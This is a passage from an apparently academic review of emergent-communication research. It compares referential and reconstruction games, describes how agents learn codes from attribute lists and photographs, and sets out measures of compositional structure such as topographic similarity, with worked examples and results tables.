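For 31 messages and five candidates, this gives 94%, close to the 92.0% the agents achieved. It also accounts for the difference between the two image games described earlier, in which agents used 13 messages with two candidates and 1,068 with twenty. Thirteen messages would allow 96% success with two candidates but only 52% with twenty.

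The code also depends on what the speaker can see. A speaker that sees the distractors, as in the 2016 game described earlier, can tailor the message to them. It might distinguish a blue circle by colour in one round and by shape in the next, so a single mapping from objects to messages no longer describes the code. A speaker that sees only the target has to send a message that distinguishes it from the distractors that usually appear. Denamganaï (2026) calls this partial observability in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a study of systems that describe a language model's internal states in English.

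The experimenter decides which distractors usually appear. Lazaridou and colleagues compared random distractors with realistic ones, which tend to appear alongside the target in photographs, so a goat was more likely to come with a sheep or a cow than with a bicycle or an aubergine. Early in training, the agents reached up to 40% success by picking at random among the candidates on the right topic, then learned more slowly. The choice of distractors also changed which concepts shared a message, because agents that must tell goats from sheep need different messages for them. On a scale where 1 means identical attributes, the median similarity of two concepts with the same message was 0.43 with random distractors and 0.17 with realistic ones, for messages of up to five symbols.

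### Choosing the target or rebuilding it

In a reconstruction game there are no distractors to avoid, so the listener's error depends only on the target and the message. Two objectives show the difference:

- referential game: −log P(target | message, candidates);
- reconstruction game: ‖R(message) − x‖².

Here x is the target as a list of numbers, R(message) is the listener's reconstruction of it, and the double bars stand for distance. Mistaking a blue circle for a blue square is penalized less than mistaking it for a red square, because the blue square is closer to the target. In a referential game, every wrong choice gets the same penalty.

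*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) works out how this difference affects the code. It defines a code as semantically consistent if two random objects that share a message are, on average, closer together than two random objects. Human words usually meet this definition, since two things called "dog" have more in common than two things picked at random.

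If the listener can learn any response, the best way to rebuild an object is to output the average of all the objects that share its message. The speaker's task is then to minimise

Σ P(m) × Var(objects that share m),

where P(m) is how often the speaker sends message m and the variance is the average squared distance from the group's average. This is also the aim of k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. In a referential game with one independently drawn distractor, the speaker's task is instead to minimise Σ P(m)². That expression depends on how many objects share each message, and ignores which objects they are.

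In the four-object world, for example, the speaker might have only two messages. The red circle is again 1010, the red square 1001, the blue circle 0110 and the blue square 0101.

| Objects that share a message | Referential objective | Reconstruction objective |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the same colour | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Those of the same shape | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Those that differ in both | 0.5 | 1 |
| Any three, with the fourth on its own | 0.625 | 0.67 |
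| All four | 1 | 1 |

A code that uses one message for the red circle and the blue square, and another for the red square and the blue circle, works as well in the referential game as a code that names the colour. In the reconstruction game, it does no better than sending the same message for every object. Objects that share a message under this code are, on average, exactly as far apart as randomly chosen ones, so the code is not semantically consistent.

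Ben Zion and colleagues prove the general result that every optimal code for the reconstruction game is semantically consistent, provided that the speaker can produce at least one such code and the listener can learn any response. They prove that some optimal codes for the referential game are not, so agents can score perfectly in that game whether or not similar objects share messages. The general result also assumes that distance reflects meaning, which is reasonable for lists of attributes but doubtful for raw pixels, where moving a shape sideways can change the image more than replacing the shape with another.

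The word "reconstruction" can mislead, because in many papers, including *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022), the listener gives a probability to every possible object, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Ben Zion and colleagues show that this loss also ignores distance, so their argument favours only objectives that measure how close the listener's guess is to the right object.

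However, the listener's design can make similarity between objects matter again. The 2022 listener predicts each attribute separately. If one message covers the red circle and the blue square, this listener has to give each colour and each shape a probability of ½, so the right object gets ¼. If the message covers the red circle and the red square, only the shape is uncertain, and the right object gets ½. A listener that could assign any probability to each object would give the right one ½ in both cases.

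Ben Zion and colleagues also trained agents with both objectives, on images of single coloured shapes and on handwritten digits from MNIST. Each message had four symbols from a set of ten. The agents were tested on finding the target among 41 candidates. For agents trained on reconstruction, the candidate closest to the rebuilt image counted as their choice. The table also compares the variance among images that share a message with the variance after randomly reassigning images to messages while keeping group sizes the same.

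| Images and training | Success among 41 | Messages used | Variance compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 32% | 307 | 48% lower |
| Shapes, referential | 62% | 252 | 18% lower |
| Digits, reconstruction | 88% | 2,524 | 64% lower |
| Digits, referential | 79% | 402 | 31% lower |

Agents trained to reconstruct images grouped similar images together much more strongly than agents in the referential game, as the theory predicts. On shapes, the agents that were better at finding the target had the less consistent code. But even the referential codes were more consistent than chance, so the networks did not learn the arbitrary groupings that the theorem allows. Agents in the referential game also used fewer messages than the reconstruction agents, especially on digits, contrary to the theory's prediction that they should benefit from using as many as they can.

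Topographic similarity is the correlation between how far apart objects are and how far apart their messages are. On shapes, it was 0.34 for reconstruction and 0.09 for the referential game. On digits, the two scores were almost equal (0.365 and 0.360). The evidence that reconstruction gives whole messages more structure therefore comes mainly from the shapes.

### When the two agents adapt too closely

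Ben Zion and colleagues compare the best possible codes. What agents learn also depends on how speaker and listener adapt to each other, which Rita, Pietquin and colleagues analysed by splitting the loss in two:

loss = H(X | M) + E[D(ρ* ‖ ρ)].

The first term, the information loss, is the uncertainty about the object X that would remain for an ideal listener who knew the speaker's code and had read the message M. It is zero if every object has its own message. The second is the co-adaptation loss. It measures the average gap between the ideal listener's probabilities, ρ*, and the actual listener's, ρ. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.)

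Two pairs of agents can have the same loss for different reasons. Suppose there are four objects, in two colours and two shapes. One speaker names only the colour, and its listener correctly splits its probability between the two shapes. The information loss is 1 bit and the co-adaptation loss is zero, so this pair needs a better code. Another speaker has a separate message for each object, but its listener gives the right object a probability of only ½. The information loss is zero and the co-adaptation loss is 1 bit, so this pair needs a better listener.

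The listener can reduce only the co-adaptation loss. The speaker can reduce both losses, so training pushes it toward messages that its listener can easily interpret. An unambiguous code can emerge without this pressure, but the experiments suggest that a structured code requires it.

In those experiments, objects had six attributes with ten values each, a million combinations in all, and the agents trained on 4,000 of them. Messages had up to ten symbols from a set of ten, more than enough to give every object its own message. The information loss soon fell to zero for both familiar and new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for familiar objects but rose for new ones. The agents were overfitting, learning the training examples at the expense of a rule that would extend to other objects. But removing the co-adaptation loss from the speaker's objective lowered accuracy on new objects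 by 15 percentage points. The speaker therefore needed a training signal from a listener, but from one that had not memorised the training set.

The researchers therefore tried regularisation, methods for limiting overfitting. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. They also removed layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. To judge the code separately from the original listener, they trained a new listener on it and measured how many attributes of unseen objects this listener got right.

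| Change to the listener | Attributes right on new objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 64% | 0.24 |
| No layer normalisation | 70% | 0.24 |
| Weight decay | 72% | 0.25 |
| Weight decay and no layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 |
| A fresh listener after each speaker update, stopped before it overfits | 95% | 0.39 |

Similar changes to the speaker did not bring comparable gains. The game, the objects and the channel were the same in every row, so an unstructured code from a standard training run is weak evidence about what kind of code the game requires. Some of the disappointing codes in earlier work may have arisen because the listeners overfitted.

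Limiting the listener's overfitting also helped in referential games with photographs, mainly when training data were scarce. It raised success on new images from 39% to 69% with one hundredth of the CelebA collection of celebrity faces, and from 94% to 97% with the full collection. In these games, however, better performance on new images did not come with higher topographic similarity.

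## From coloured shapes to photographs: what the agents see

Coloured shapes became the standard objects in referential games because each has a known description, which a holiday photograph lacks. An experimenter who knows that the target is a blue square can check whether the message contains a symbol for blue. The experimenter can also keep blue squares out of training and see later what the agents do with one. Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input*, limited their objects to colour and shape because this gave them full control of the experiment and let them analyse the results closely.

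Many researchers simplify further and replace the picture with a list of attribute values. Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate in their survey, 18 used only symbolic input, 11 used only raw input such as images, and 5 used both. The share using only symbolic input has hardly changed, from 12 of the 23 studies before 2022 to 6 of the 11 since. The survey concentrates on compositional codes, so its list may not represent the whole field. In *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues complain that the experiments have barely changed in twenty years, pointing to studies from 2002 and 2019 that both described the world with eight binary digits.

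### What a list of attributes gives away

An attribute list separates colour from shape before the game begins. It can also give a code some structure, because neural networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. The lists for the red circle (1010) and the red square (1001) share an entry for red, so a speaker may reuse part of a message for both objects without having to discover that red is a property they share.

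Some of the structure in a code can come from the input and the network rather than from communication. Lazaridou and colleagues found some evidence of this in a 2018 study, when they looked at the messages of untrained agents with random weights. These agents won no more often than chance, but they already tended to give similar objects somewhat similar messages.

In the same study, agents given lists of attributes did not always develop a code built from attributes. The objects were everyday concepts with about 11 attributes each, but the agents with the shortest messages used each message for about a dozen concepts. Groups of that size are enough to win more than 90% of rounds with five candidates, as calculated earlier.

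Lazaridou and colleagues then tested the agents on objects they had not seen in training, with chance accuracy at 20%. Some were real concepts, such as a mouse. Others were invented by drawing attributes independently, either according to how common they were (which might produce a mouse-like animal with wheels) or with equal probability (which might produce a square, red, furry, metallic object).

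| Objects | Up to 2 symbols | Up to 5 symbols | Up to 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts used in training | 92.0% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| New real concepts | 74.2% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Invented objects, common attributes more likely | 39.3% | 40.5% | 47.0% |
| Invented objects, all attributes equally likely | 31.2% | 32.2% | 42.6% |

When messages could have up to ten symbols, 98% of the speaker's messages for new real concepts had not appeared in training, yet the listener usually understood them. Lazaridou and colleagues take this as evidence of structure. It is fair evidence, but the two-symbol agents invented almost no new messages and still won 74.2% of rounds by reusing old messages for new concepts. The ability to form new messages seems to have added only a few percentage points to the agents' success rate.

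Success fell by almost half on the invented objects, such as a mouse on wheels. A speaker that named attributes one at a time should have coped fairly well with these, because it would already have ways to express "has a tail" and "has wheels". The agents had presumably come to rely on attributes that go together in ordinary things. Their messages also suggest this, since 32% of mammals shared the same first two symbols, as did 36% of vehicles and 11% of tools. The messages look more like names for kinds of thing than lists of properties.

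### Learning colour and shape from pixels

Choi and colleagues tested whether agents could develop a structured code while also learning to see. They used a physics simulator to draw single objects in eight colours and five shapes, with 100 images of each of the 40 combinations. The object's position varied between images, which made it hard for the agents to win by matching pixels.

In their game, the speaker sees one image and the listener sees another. The listener must decide whether both show the same kind of object, rather than choose from a row of candidates. The agents swap roles every round. Each message has up to 20 symbols, drawn from a set of five.

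The speaker composes its message by the "obverter" technique, which rests on an assumption people also make in conversation, namely that the other person's mind works much like one's own. Each agent has a single network for both speaking and listening. When it speaks, it uses the network as follows:

1. It tries each of the five symbols as the start of a message and calculates how confident it would be, as a listener, that the message described the image in front of it.
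2. It keeps the symbol that gives the highest confidence.
3. It tries all five symbols again in the next position, and so on.
4. It stops when its confidence passes a set threshold, or when the message reaches 20 symbols.

Only the listener learns from the round. The message is a fixed input to the listener, so ordinary backpropagation works without passing a gradient through the speaker's choice of symbols. The speaker improves when it takes its turn as listener, because both roles use the same weights.

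In early trials with randomly paired objects, the agents' messages encoded colour but not shape. Colour alone distinguishes the target from 36 of the 40 possible objects, and the agents' success rate levelled off between 90% and 92%.

Choi and colleagues solved this by controlling the mix of pairs. They made 25% of the pairs the same in shape and colour, 30% the same shape in different colours, and 20% the same colour in different shapes, and drew the remaining 25% at random. With this mix, two agents that used only colour would succeed about 77.5% of the time, only slightly more often than a listener that always answered "different", which would succeed roughly 74% of the time.

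The agents then went through a stage in which they succeeded without an orderly code. After 6,940 rounds they were right 93.1% of the time, although each agent had dozens of names for a red sphere and the two agents' names did not overlap. By round 16,760 success had risen only to 98.0%, but each kind of object now had between one and four names, which the agents largely shared.

These names had a grammar of sorts. For red objects, the number of initial *a*'s gave the shape: four for a box, three for a cylinder, two for a sphere, one for a capsule and none for an ellipsoid. A final *c* or *e* meant red. Green and yellow objects followed the same pattern with other endings. But for blue, white, cyan and magenta, the agents mostly used runs of *b*'s, so "box" had one name for half the colours and another for the rest. The code was also ambiguous in places, since *aaaa* could mean a green cylinder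 (*aaa* plus *a*) or a yellow sphere (*aa* plus *aa*).

In a further run, Choi and colleagues held out five combinations, such as the blue box. When one player saw a held-out object and the other saw each of the 40 kinds in turn, the agents were right between 90% and 97% of the time. A listener that always said "different" would have scored 97.5%, so the rounds in which both players saw the new object, and the right answer was "same", are more useful. The agents were right in 80% to 100% of those rounds, so the listener did recognise most of the new descriptions.

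The experiment shows that a partly compositional code can arise from pixels, but the experimenters had decided that colour and shape would matter. They varied position so that it would be useless, and chose the pairs so that neither colour nor shape alone would be enough.

### Four versions of one game

Lazaridou and colleagues used very similar pictures, with the same numbers of colours and shapes, in a referential game where the listener picks the target from several candidates. They ran four versions of the game, then tested how accurately a simple classifier could recover the object's position, shape and colour from the speaker's internal vector for each image. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time for position and shape and 12% for colour.

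| Game | Candidates | Listener's picture of the target | Messages used | Success in training | Position recovered | Shape recovered | Colour recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Same as the speaker's | 1,068 | 93.7% | 95% | 90% | 25% |
| B | 2 | Same as the speaker's | 13 | 93.2% | 89% | 41% | 64% |
| C | 2 | Target in another place | 8 | 86.0% | 86% | 44% | 66% |
| D | 2 | Target in another place, colours reduced to five | 5 | 90.4% | 89% | 47% | 82% |

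In game A, the beginning of the message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. This is a sensible way to pick out one picture among twenty, and people often do the same. The messages also seem to have carried some information about shape but little about colour. Lazaridou and colleagues calculated that a listener that knew only the object's exact position and shape would win 92.1% of rounds, close to the agents' actual score.

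In game B, the 13 messages no longer corresponded clearly to any attribute. In game C, the listener saw the target in a different position, so position became useless and the agents switched mainly to colour. They communicated colour rather badly, winning fewer than the 93.2% of rounds that perfect knowledge of colour would have won. In game D, they named only the colour.

The speaker's network still registered position in games C and D, although position was no help there. An agent can therefore extract information from a picture without communicating it. Shape was hard to recover in these two games, and Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that agents must be able to separate an attribute from the rest of the picture before they can communicate about it. The causal link could also run the other way, since training puts little pressure on a network to represent shape clearly if relying on colour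 wins nine rounds in ten.

Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the codes were ad hoc conventions, fitted to one situation. They compare these codes to the private names that pairs of people invent when they repeatedly describe the same abstract figures to each other. The contrast with the obverter experiment supports this reading. The pictures were much alike, but the agents in one experiment named both colour and shape, while those in the other named only colour. The experiments also used different training methods, so the choice of picture pairs may not be the whole explanation, but pixel input alone did not determine which properties the agents named.

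### Photographs and the noise test

Photographs of real things seemed likely to bring the agents' concepts closer to human ones. They usually come from ImageNet, which Rita and colleagues describe as having 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. In the 2016 game, Lazaridou and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs for each of 463 concepts. They passed each photograph through VGG, a network already trained on human-labelled images to recognise objects, and gave the agents its output instead of the pixels. This output was a list of either 1,000 or 4,096 numbers.

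The result depended on the speaker's design. The speaker mentioned earlier that used only two symbols was a generic network, and its symbols roughly separated living from non-living things. A second design, which compared the target and the distractor one number at a time, won 100% of rounds and used up to 58 of the 100 available symbols.

To see whether these symbols stood for anything like human categories, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the concepts by the symbol they most often received. Each concept belonged to one of 20 categories, such as mammals or weapons, and they measured the "purity" of the groups, or the percentage of concepts that belonged to the most common category in their group. Purity reached 46%, 27 points above chance. In a second game, they showed the two players different photographs of the same kinds of thing. If the target was a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua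 and the listener a Boston terrier. The players could no longer rely on the details of a shared picture, and purity rose slightly, from 41% to 45% in the comparable set-up.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both games and examined the agents' internal vectors. For every pair of test images, they calculated how similar the two images were in the speaker's vectors, in the listener's, and in the VGG output that both agents had received. They then correlated these sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the image pairs, ordered from most to least similar, came out in the same order in both sets.

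The researchers expected the speaker's and listener's representations to converge with the input, since the input came from VGG, which already grouped pictures by the kind of object they showed. The two agents' representations did converge with each other (0.98), but both moved away from the input (0.33). In the few runs where communication failed, they stayed closer to it. One pair of avocado photographs had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the speaker's vectors. Photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had almost nothing in common in the input (0.02) but were very similar in the speaker's vectors (0.94).

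The agents' internal representations of pictures of the same concept became less alike. This rules out the possibility that the agents had merely stopped noticing differences between dogs, for example, because they never had to tell one dog from another. In that case, the representations should have become more alike.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image vectors with random numbers. The table gives success rates for agents from each game, where chance is 50%.

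| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs of the same concepts | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents could manage this if the speaker sent *a* whenever the first number in the target's vector was larger than the first number in the distractor's, and *b* otherwise. The listener could apply the same rule without knowing what either picture showed, and the rule would work just as well on noise. The agents' own rule was probably more complicated, but it behaved similarly. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target and the distractor, the speaker's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the noise pairs. The speaker was using its symbols to compare the two inputs, not to name what was in either.

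Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had extracted no concept-level information, which goes slightly too far. Agents trained on identical photographs still won 72% of rounds when the players saw different photographs of the same concepts, so their symbols must have carried some information about the kind of object. But the agents did better on noise than on two different pictures of a dog, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their symbols worked like words. Showing the players different photographs during training did not solve the problem, and it made the game much harder to learn. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, compared with 96 of 100 in the original game.

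*On the Pitfalls of Visual Learning in Referential Games* (Verma, 2022) found that agents can communicate successfully even if their visual features come from a network with random weights. Such a network has never learned to recognise anything, but it still gives different outputs for different pictures, which may be all the agents need. The paper also highlighted the image regions that most affected a network's output, and found that the agents often relied on regions unrelated to the objects. Training agents in a population pushed them towards higher-level features.

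*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares such codes to hashing. A hash is a short string, calculated from a file, that identifies the file without describing its contents. A speaker that hashes pixels could win every round of an image game without having a word for anything in the pictures.

### Making the shortcut fail

Hashing works only if both players have the same pixels. *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) therefore describes experiments in which only the speaker's image is noisy or rotated. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) developed the same idea on a much larger scale. They borrowed it from self-supervised learning, in which networks learn by matching altered versions of the same unlabelled picture.

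Their agents started with no visual training and learned from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The speaker saw only the target and sent a single symbol from a set of 2,048. The listener had to find the target among 128 candidates. In half of the set-ups, each agent saw its own randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred version of each picture. The researchers also had the two agents share one visual network in some set-ups. They tested all the agents on new photographs, on photographs from 80 new categories, and on images of pure noise.

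| Pictures in training | Visual networks | New photographs | New categories | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

Chance is 0.8%, so the agents trained on altered pictures could not communicate about noise at all. They also did worse on photographs. The agents with the highest success rate on photographs used symbols that had no significant relation to the categories of the pictures, so anyone who compared only those success rates would have picked the wrong code.

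Agents trained on the altered pictures developed symbols that people can partly interpret. One symbol covered birds on branches, another dogs indoors, and another things that glow in the dark. These do not match ImageNet's categories or single English words, which helps to explain why they also worked for new categories. The agents also learned useful visual features. A simple classifier using the speaker's features correctly classified 59.0% of test photographs, compared with 60.6% for a standard self-supervised method and 76.5% for a network trained on human labels. For agents trained on identical pictures, the figure was below 5%.

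The number of distractors during training also mattered. In a further experiment from *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, agents trained with a single distractor, as in most earlier games, found the target among 128 candidates only 7.3% of the time.

Showing the two players different things seems to matter more than varying the pictures. *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication* (2023), whose agents described where objects stood in relation to each other, tested these separately. The agents learned better visual features when speaker and listener saw different versions of a scene, but adding variety to the pictures without this difference brought no improvement.

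Dessì and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could not develop a compositional code because each message was a single symbol. They also note that the distractors were random, whereas a person who points out a dog often has to distinguish it from other dogs. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) takes up this second limit by grading image games into four levels according to how similar the distractors are to the target.

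### A thousand candidates

Chaabouni and colleagues increased the number of candidates to 1,024 and let the speaker send ten symbols from a set of 20, which allows about ten trillion messages. They used pictures from ImageNet and faces from CelebA. A fixed network, pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, processed every picture first, so the agents did not have to learn to see, as they did in the work of Dessì and colleagues.

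Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 1,024 initially made training unstable. Average training success fell from 98.9% to 76.0%, with large differences between runs. Chaabouni and colleagues raised it to 98.3% by penalising sudden changes in the speaker's behaviour. Some of the difficulty of a richer game may therefore come from the training method rather than the communication problem.

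They then showed that games with few candidates can hide large differences between codes. Agents trained with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates all scored above 99.7% when they chose among 16 new ImageNet pictures. When they chose among 1,024, they scored 87%, 93% and 96% respectively. These differences would not have shown up in a typical experiment, which has fewer than 20 candidates.

Harder games also produced more informative messages. Chaabouni and colleagues trained new listeners to identify celebrities from the messages alone. These listeners succeeded 15.5% of the time if the speaker had trained with 16 candidates, and 44.0% of the time if it had trained with 1,024. Other new listeners learned to redraw the faces. Their portraits were blurry, and tended to match the originals in gender, make-up and hair colour, but not in whether the person was smiling.

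However, the codes worked much less well on a new kind of image. When agents trained on ImageNet played with CelebA faces, their average success fell from 96% to 37%. This is still far above chance (0.1%), but it varied widely between pairs. Two pairs whose ImageNet scores differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point scored 28% and 68% on the faces. They had evidently solved the same game in different ways, which their ImageNet scores did not reveal. A code that had only been used to distinguish animals, vehicles and tools might be expected to struggle with a thousand faces, as a person's vocabulary would.

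Larger populations did not reliably improve performance. With 50 speakers and 50 listeners, success on new images was slightly higher than for a single pair on CelebA (90.7% against 89.0%) and slightly lower on ImageNet (95.3% against 96.1%). Success improved on both collections when the speakers also learned to imitate the most successful speaker. The mixed results fit poorly with Verma's finding that a population encourages better visual features, although Verma examined the features the agents used and Chaabouni and colleagues mainly examined their performance.

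Researchers still often give agents a ready-made visual network and train them only to communicate. In their 2026 study of conventions, Toquebiau and colleagues also passed celebrity faces and everyday scenes through a network already trained to process images. This saves a lot of computing, but such experiments cannot show how agents would learn to divide up a scene by themselves.

### Scenes with a known answer

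CLEVR is a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, in various colours and sizes, on a plain floor. It is a compromise between lists and photographs, because the pictures are fairly realistic and the experimenter still knows every attribute. In *Learning to Refer*, Künkele and Dobnik (2025) used an extended version of the scene-generating program to control exactly how the target differed from the other objects.

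Künkele and Dobnik's speaker received a separate image of each object, always with the target first. The listener saw the whole scene and indicated the target's location by spreading probability over a 14-by-14 grid. The score was the share of probability that fell on the nine squares around the target. They tried many combinations of message length and number of symbols. For comparison, they trained one listener on random messages and another on correct English descriptions such as "small green cylinder".

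| Scene | Random messages | Best pair of agents | Listener with English descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distractor | 62% | 96% | 95% |
| Four distractors | 50% | 84% | 92% |
| Six to nine distractors that differ from the target only in colour | 42% | 68% | 95% |

The best results overstate how well the agents communicate. Nearly every setting led to successful communication with one distractor, but with four, only 8 of 30 settings did better than random messages, and only 2 did in the scenes where only colour distinguished the target. The number of symbols also had to be moderate, as no setting with 100 symbols succeeded in the two harder kinds of scene.

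With random messages, the listener still scored 50%, while choosing blindly among the five objects would score about 20%. Künkele and Dobnik do not explain why. The listener may have learned to look for the odd one out, since the target was always unique in its scene while the distractors could resemble each other. Without the random-message comparison, a score of 50% might have looked like modest communication.

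The last column shows that the same type of listener found the target easily when it received English words, so it could see the colours and connect them to symbols. The speaker's network could also pick out the relevant attributes. When Künkele and Dobnik trained it to produce English descriptions, it got 93% of them entirely right in the scenes where colour mattered, and 69% in those with four distractors. The agents could therefore mostly handle each half of the task separately, but they failed when they had to invent a code and learn to interpret it at the same time. They had the most trouble with colour, although agents in the earlier shape games had relied on it.

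### What better pictures changed

Richer input removed the worry that agents in referential games might depend on someone else to divide up the world for them. Agents can learn to see and communicate at the same time from more than a million photographs, and can then refer to kinds of things they have never seen.

Moving from coloured shapes to photographs did not by itself make the agents' codes more like human language. The agents took up properties that people would recognise when something in the game made those properties useful: pairs that differed only in shape, a listener with a different view of the target, or a thousand rival pictures. The experimenter therefore still influences what the agents communicate, though less openly than with an attribute list. Dessì and colleagues randomly changed the colours in every photograph, which removed a shortcut but also made colour unreliable,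 so agents trained that way would have little reason to invent a word for red.

Photographs also lack the known set of attributes that made it attractive to test agents' messages on coloured shapes. Chaabouni and colleagues found no significant correlation between topographic similarity, the field's usual measure of structure, and success on new images. This held even for the CelebA faces, which come with 40 labelled attributes, such as glasses and blond hair. The agents may have had no systematic code, or they may have described the faces systematically using attributes that nobody had labelled.

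## Measuring the structure of a code and its use on new combinations

When the experimenter knows the attributes of every object, a program can calculate how closely a code follows them. Researchers have proposed more than half a dozen formulas for this. They also test whether the agents can communicate about combinations of attributes that never appeared in training. Results so far only partly support the expectation that codes that score well on the formulas will also do well on this test. Researchers might expect this because people describe new things by recombining familiar words.

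### Topographic similarity

In a compositional code, changing one part of the meaning changes only one part of the message, so similar objects should have similar messages. Topographic similarity puts a number on this. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby described it in 2006, in work on simulated language evolution. According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), Lazaridou and colleagues reintroduced it for neural agents in 2018. The usual calculation has three steps:

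1. For each pair of objects, count the attributes on which they differ.
2. For each pair of messages, count how many symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. This is the edit distance.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

Here are the distances for the two codes in the four-object example.

| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Edit distance, compositional code | Edit distance, holistic code |
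|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The compositional code's message distances match the object distances, so its score is 1. For the holistic code, the object distances and the edit distances both average 4/3. The products of each pair's two deviations from this average add up to −2/3. The squared deviations add up to 4/3 in each column, so the correlation is −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5. The correlation is negative because the objects with nothing in common have messages that differ in only one symbol.

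In this small world, all 8 compositional codes score 1 and all 16 holistic codes score −0.5, so the average over the 24 unambiguous codes is 0. With more objects, many scores in between are possible.

### Three narrower measures

Topographic similarity doesn't show how a message encodes its meaning. Two codes can have the same score even if one depends on the order of the symbols and the other doesn't. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) therefore introduced two measures in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, each of which tests for one way of encoding meaning.

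Positional disentanglement tests whether each position in the message concerns a single attribute. The score for position j is

[I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ),

and the code's score is the average over all positions. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the symbol sⱼ reduces uncertainty about an attribute. The attribute that the position reveals most about is a₁, and a₂ is the runner-up. H is the entropy of the symbols in that position. In the holistic code, the second symbol gives 1 bit about shape and nothing about colour, so that position scores 1. The first symbol on its own gives no information about either attribute and scores 0. The average is 0.5.

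Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula, but replaces the symbol in position j with the number of times a given symbol occurs anywhere in the message. It then averages over symbols. It assumes that a symbol means the same thing wherever it appears, as the nouns do in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". Positional disentanglement suits phrases like "orange orange", an example from Bailey and colleagues, in which the first word names a colour and the second a fruit.

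Context independence, which Ben Bogin and colleagues proposed in 2018, assumes a one-to-one match between symbols and attribute values. For each value, such as red, the program finds the symbol that predicts it best and calculates

p(symbol | value) × p(value | symbol).

The first factor drops if the speaker sometimes uses another symbol for red, and the second drops if the symbol sometimes appears without red. The score is the average over all values.

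The next table applies all four measures to five unambiguous codes. It lists each code's messages in the order red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square.

| Code | Messages | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | Context independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | *ac, ad, bc, bd* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holistic | *ac, bd, bc, ad* | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
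| Same two symbols in both positions | *aa, ab, ba, bb* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Two words for red | *ac, ed, bc, bd* | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| One message reversed | *ac, ad, bc, db* | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

If the same symbol in a different position counts as a different symbol, only the holistic code has no symbols with constant meanings. Yet it has higher positional disentanglement than the code with one reversed message.

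The measures also disagree about codes that agents develop themselves. Across all of Chaabouni and colleagues' successful runs, topographic similarity correlated at only 0.08 with positional disentanglement and 0.38 with bag-of-symbols disentanglement. The two disentanglement measures correlated at 0.31 with each other. Topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement also tended to be lower when the agents had a larger channel, so scores from experiments with different channels are hard to compare.

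### Synonyms, word order and negation

Human languages would do poorly on some of these measures. In the code with two words for red, the speaker uses *a* for the red circle and *e* for the red square. A listener who knows both words understands every message, and could also understand *ec*. But the messages for the two red objects differ in both symbols, so topographic similarity falls to 0.71.

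Free word order has a similar effect. If *b* means blue and *d* means square wherever they appear, *db* is as clear as *bd*. But the edit distance from *ad* to *db* is 2, although both messages mention a square. Measures that ignore order are unaffected.

Negation can lower topographic similarity much more. Suppose *!* negates every word after it. The speaker can then call the blue square *!ac* (neither red nor a circle) and the blue circle *!ad* (neither red nor a square), while the red objects remain *ac* and *ad*. Anyone who knows the four symbols can decode every message. But one extra symbol turns a description into its opposite, so the topographic similarity is −0.5, the same as for the holistic code.

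Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, tested seven measures on codes of this kind. They call a code trivially compositional if the meaning of a message is the overlap of the meanings of its parts. "Blue circle" works like this because it picks out things that are both blue and circular, but "good cook" doesn't, because a good cook need not be a good person. They wrote nine codes by hand, mostly for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. One code was trivially compositional, six combined their parts in more complicated ways, one was holistic, and one was random.

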